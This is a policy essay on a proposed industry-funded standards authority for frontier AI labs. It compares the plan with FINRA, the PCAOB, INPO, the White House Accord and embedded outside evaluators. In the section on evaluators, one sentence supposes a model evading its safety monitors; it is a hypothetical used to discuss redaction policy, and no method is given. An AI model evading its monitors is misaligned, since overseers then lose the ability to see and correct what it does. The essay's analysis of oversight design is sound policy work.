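Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the original idea in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a US standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source developers on its board. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a great deal of computing power. Any company whose model passed a threshold on the body's benchmarks would count as a frontier lab. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

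Hassabis is proposing rules for his own company and its rivals, but parts of the plan are less self-serving than one might expect. It exempts start-ups and academics whose models fall below the threshold, so it would not burden the smallest competitors. He also wants the body to develop secret tests that labs can't train their models to pass. Until it can do so, the labs would help write the tests.

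According to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis' proposal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic basically agreed on outside testing and on a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with help from the Treasury. According to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

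Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing their own standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three labs would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

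Stan lists three reported tasks: setting standards for pre-release tests, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. The September reports left open who would sit on the board, how the companies would share the cost, and how the authority would enforce its standards. If an Anthropic model failed a test, the authority might fine the company, publish the result, or only send a letter.

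Without federal oversight, the authority may be more independent of the White House. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that no federal supervisor can now be independent. He writes that every agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and that the Treasury's version would have reported to an official the President could fire. Anthropic's quarrel with the administration makes political control a practical worry for the labs. But a private authority can bind only companies that choose to join it, and Meta has given little sign that it would.

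### FINRA's board and its supervisor

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. Its board has typically had 22 governors: 11 from the public, 10 from the industry, and the chief executive. Small, medium-sized and large firms elect seven of the industry governors in separate contests, much as member banks of different sizes elect Reserve Bank directors. The board itself appoints the public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a broker, though a person who left a brokerage firm more than a year ago can qualify.

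The public governors therefore make up exactly half the board and outnumber the industry governors by only one. If one public governor regularly sided with the industry, the other ten could at best tie the vote, and only with the support of the chief executive, whose budget the firms fund. In 2017 PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, complained that many public governors had ties to the financial industry.

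The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) limits the damage a captured board could do. It can reject most new FINRA rules, amend existing ones, hear appeals from brokers whom FINRA has punished, and remove governors for cause. The law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, so a firm it expels usually has to close. By contrast, a lab that disliked the planned authority's decision could resign and keep selling its models.

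In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't exercise such power alone. An AI authority with the legal power to block releases, which Hassabis wants it to have eventually, would face the same objection unless a public agency reviewed its decisions.

FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board found that examiners had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford, who was running a $7 billion fraud. The SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and hadn't stopped him either, so the failure is weak evidence about self-regulation in particular. Both regulators also missed the larger fraud of Bernard Madoff, whose brother had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor.

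In 2019 Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that around a third of those were repeat offenders. Of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44 percent found another in the industry within a year. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, evidently let many offenders stay, though the study doesn't show whether a government agency would have removed more of them. The study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' records.

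Brokers can ask arbitrators to delete complaints from those records. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in 2021 that brokers who had complaints deleted were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit misconduct later. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023, with the SEC's approval. An AI authority would face a similar problem if labs could have embarrassing incidents removed from its register.

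### Accountants after Enron

American accounting firms used to review one another. Shortly after the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, Deloitte completed a review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and passed the firm. The Public Oversight Board, a private body funded by the accountants' professional body, oversaw these reviews. When the board tried in 2000 to examine whether firms were independent of their clients, the profession refused to pay for the work.

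Congress replaced this system in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can fine them. The SEC appoints its five full-time members, and no more than two can be current or former certified public accountants. Members can't take payments from accounting firms, apart from fixed retirement benefits. The cap on accountants is much stricter than FINRA's one-year limit, because it counts past careers no matter how long ago they ended. Under an equivalent rule, at most two of five members of an AI authority could ever have worked for a frontier lab.

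A compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, and the SEC approves its budget. The accounting firms the PCAOB inspects can't cut off its funding the way they cut off the old board's.

Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) tested whether inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) matter by comparing foreign auditors of US-listed companies, some based in countries that allowed the inspections and others in countries that blocked them. Auditors who could expect an inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. This is good evidence for outside inspection, but it doesn't separate the effect of the cap on accountants on the board from the effect of the board's powers.

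The cap covers only the board's members. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. It paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. An AI authority's confidential tests could leak in the same way if a tester hoped for a job at Google, even if the board itself were impeccable.

The PCAOB has also become more exposed to politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. That July its chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The SEC has since appointed Jim Logothetis, a former Ernst & Young partner, as chair. The cap permits this, and a chair who knows how audits go wrong may be a good one, but the appointment also shows how much a regulator's direction can change under the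 same membership rules.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Chief executives of its member companies hold most of its board seats. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits each American nuclear plant, and INPO rates the plant. The executives learn one another's ratings at a private annual meeting. A poor rating is embarrassing there and can also raise the company's insurance costs.

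In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that competitors would judge one another harshly because another serious accident anywhere could have closed every nuclear plant. The clearest case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) told the owner's board that the company's managers were to blame, and the chief executive and president soon left. But INPO had criticised the plant for years, and the owner changed its leadership only after the government closed the plant.

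The industry's safety figures improved. An average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Government regulation became stricter over the same period, so INPO was not solely responsible for the improvement. Both INPO and the commission missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

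AI labs share some of the nuclear companies' reasons to monitor one another, since a disaster with an OpenAI model could bring harsh rules for Google too. But most power companies had regional monopolies in 1979, so an engineer could inspect another company's plant without learning how to take its customers. A Google tester with full access to OpenAI's unreleased model would learn a great deal that could help Google compete. INPO, the nuclear industry's own oversight body, also keeps its reports confidential, which encourages engineers to be frank but gives the public no way to judge the reports. If AI labs did the same, a lab that failed a review could keep advertising its commitment to safety.

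INPO may soon provide a natural test of how much private oversight depends on public oversight. In 2025 Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules and dismissed one of its commissioners. If the commission becomes more lenient and plants perform as well as before, that would strengthen the case for peer oversight.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers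 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the risks.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. Each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have "minimum internal standards" for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditor's findings.

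The White House statement presents the minimum standards as each company's own commitment and names no outside drafter. The companies therefore appear to be writing their own standards and choosing and paying the auditors. If a lab's standard commits it to reviewing 5 percent of its AI agents' actions, an auditor can confirm that it did so without considering whether 5 percent was enough.

Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The published commitments don't provide for this, since they neither let Google inspect OpenAI nor require OpenAI to show Google its results. INPO's members do police one another, which is partly why a poor INPO rating hurts them.

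Government officials could still give the standards more substance. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Their task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to settle how the government should handle AI. That deadline falls in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' standards are due. The task force will also commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers. If those advisers are the President's council, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sergey Brin of Google could help advise the government on "model control and accountability" while their companies write their own controls.

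Auditors have asked for rules too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of checks on auditors a giant loophole in the accord. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces come from people in the auditing business, who would gain from a rule that only qualified firms may do this work. They are still right that a lab can currently pick the cheapest or friendliest firm. The planned authority's power to certify auditors might help, but if three labs controlled the authority, they would be certifying their own auditors.

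### Outside evaluators inside the labs

Some labs have let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

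The main question is who decides whether a redaction is narrow. If METR found that an Anthropic model had evaded its monitors, Anthropic might legitimately keep the method secret, but not the evasion itself. Publishing the number of redactions and having a neutral referee settle disputes would let readers tell whether redactions protect trade secrets or the company's reputation. Delays also matter, because a warning published after a model's release can't influence the decision to release it.

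Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners bank supervisors station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority, whereas a lab grants its evaluators access by contract and can decline to renew it. Even legal authority may not keep an embedded examiner independent. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed stationed at Goldman Sachs, said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank before they dismissed her in 2012. The New York Fed denied it, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about the finding.

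Evaluators also still have social ties to the labs. METR, for example, traces its origins to Paul Christiano, who is now an OpenAI Foundation director. That isn't a reason to reject METR's work, but an AI company should not be able to choose every outsider who examines it.

### The safeguards compared

| Arrangement | Who governs it | Who pays | Public supervisor | Penalties | What it publishes |
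|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | 11 public governors, ten from the industry and the chief executive | Brokerage firms | SEC | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Disciplinary decisions and brokers' records |
| PCAOB | Five full-time members, at most two of them accountants | Listed companies and brokers, by compulsory levy | SEC | Fines, loss of registration | Part of each inspection report |
| INPO | Mostly power-company executives | Power companies | None, but a federal agency regulates the plants | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs | Very little |
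| White House Accord | Each company, with a review by its board | Each company | A task force without enforcement powers under the accord | None | A roadmap for controls |
| Planned AI authority | Undecided | Undecided, probably the labs | None | Undecided | Undecided |

FINRA and the PCAOB have rules about who sits on their boards, but they also have a supervisor that can overrule them and penalties that companies can't escape by resigning. If the labs copied only FINRA's mix of governors, they would leave out much of what makes its public seats useful. INPO is a better precedent for a private authority, but even INPO works alongside a public regulator that can close a plant.

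### Can other people pay for the standards?

In July the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by former National Security Agency and NIST officials and a digital policy specialist. It proposes splitting an oversight body into three parts to keep the labs from funding the rules. One part would write specifications of what "safe" and "tested" mean, using only non-industry money. Another would build shared testing equipment, which labs could fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons. A third would carry out the evaluations. The paper compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

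The split makes sense financially because writing the specifications is much cheaper than testing. If 60 specialists cost $500,000 each a year, including overheads, the specifications would cost $30 million a year. Governments could easily afford that, and the labs would pay the far larger computing bill.

Neutral money is harder to find. Federal funding would give the White House the influence that Gadinis fears. Foundations might pay, but several of the largest donors to AI safety made their money from technology companies, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely OpenAI stock. Read strictly, the proposal would not let a dollar generated by an AI company influence the standards, which would rule out much of the field's philanthropy. Several allied governments could share the cost, which would limit any one government's influence.

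The labs could also affect the specifications through the testing tools they fund. If they paid for excellent tools to test for cyberattacks and none to test for manipulation of users, the drafters could write a strict clause on manipulation, but nobody could verify compliance with it. The drafters should therefore also decide which tools the industry's money buys.

The history of accounting standards suggests that control over the money matters more than where it comes from. In the early 1990s the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which relied on contributions and sales of its publications, proposed that companies count employees' stock options as an expense. Companies protested, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and the board retreated. In 2002 Congress gave the board a compulsory levy on listed companies, which had to pay even if they opposed its rules. Two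 years later it made the same change, and the rule survived a House vote of 312 to 111 to restrict it. The Enron scandal had made accounting reform much more popular, so the board's success was not due to the levy alone.

A levy on labs in proportion to their computing power or revenue would fail the Council on Foreign Relations' test, but it could protect the drafters almost as well. A levy would require a law, but without one, the founders of the planned authority could approximate it by paying ten years of the authority's costs in advance into a trust they didn't control.

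### Public seats and scarce experts

The same proposal warns that expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies. A board that excluded everyone who had ever worked for a lab might therefore lack expertise it needs, like the drug panel without a cardiologist. If the board excluded only people who had worked for a lab in the past year, its public seats might go to people who left OpenAI 13 months earlier and still own its shares. The limit on former employees should therefore come with a ban on owning lab shares, since former employees can end that tie at once.

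Board members also don't need to do the testing themselves. The PCAOB's three non-accountants rely on inspectors who know auditing. An AI authority could likewise hire former lab staff as testers and reserve most board seats for people with experience running nuclear safety, aviation or hospitals. These board members would be slower to spot a technical trick but better placed to ask why a lab had missed three deadlines, and they wouldn't need a job in AI afterwards.

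Full-time posts would help make members who come from labs loyal to the authority. Gadinis points to the international accounting standard-setter, which began in 1973 as a professional club. In 2001 its members became full-time, left their firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Regulators later gained a veto over appointments but not over the standards. This model would suit the planned authority better than copying FINRA's board, since it keeps out both current lab employees and direct orders from the White House. It would not remove political pressure, though. In October 2008 the international board took only days to relax a rule on how banks valued their assets, and skipped the usual public comment, because the EU had threatened to change the rule itself.

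### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit shows the legal risk the labs would take if their planned authority coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested it might. It doesn't concern the authority itself, however, and similar public statements don't prove a conspiracy.

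Federal supervision would reduce the antitrust risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to some practices of securities firms because the SEC had the power to oversee them. In 2015 it ruled against North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, after the board told non-dentists who charged less for teeth whitening to stop offering it. The board was a state agency, but it had no antitrust immunity because the state had not actively supervised it. A private authority in which competing labs decided who could release a model would have a weaker claim to immunity than the board had.

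The 2004 law that reduced the damages a standards body can owe applies only to bodies whose procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. The labs therefore have a legal reason to admit outsiders. But the law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so admitting outsiders wouldn't make it legally safe for them to agree on release dates. They could lower the legal risk further by letting the authority publish test results and having each company decide separately how to respond. That would protect competition, but the lab that built a dangerous model would decide whether to release it.

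The suspicion that safety rules can shut out rivals also appears outside the lawsuit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the large American labs of forming a "cartel". He accepted the need for guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them". Cohere competes with the founders, so it has its own interest in weak common rules, but giving a company of its size a seat on the body would be an easy way to test whether the founders want a common standard or a way to keep rivals out.

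### Acceptance abroad

The Council on Foreign Relations authors expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says it is unclear why China would heed such a body. A federal supervisor would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because foreign governments would then be accepting tests that the White House could influence.

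Independence from the companies seems to matter more. Gadinis notes that more than 140 jurisdictions now require the international accounting standards, which spread after the board cut its ties to the firms. The United States never adopted them for its own companies, so even a well-designed body may fail to win over a country that prefers its own rules. Foreign governments also don't have to accept all of the authority's work. The EU could use the authority's test methods and still decide for itself which models are safe enough, provided the authority publishes enough detail for European testers to repeat the results.
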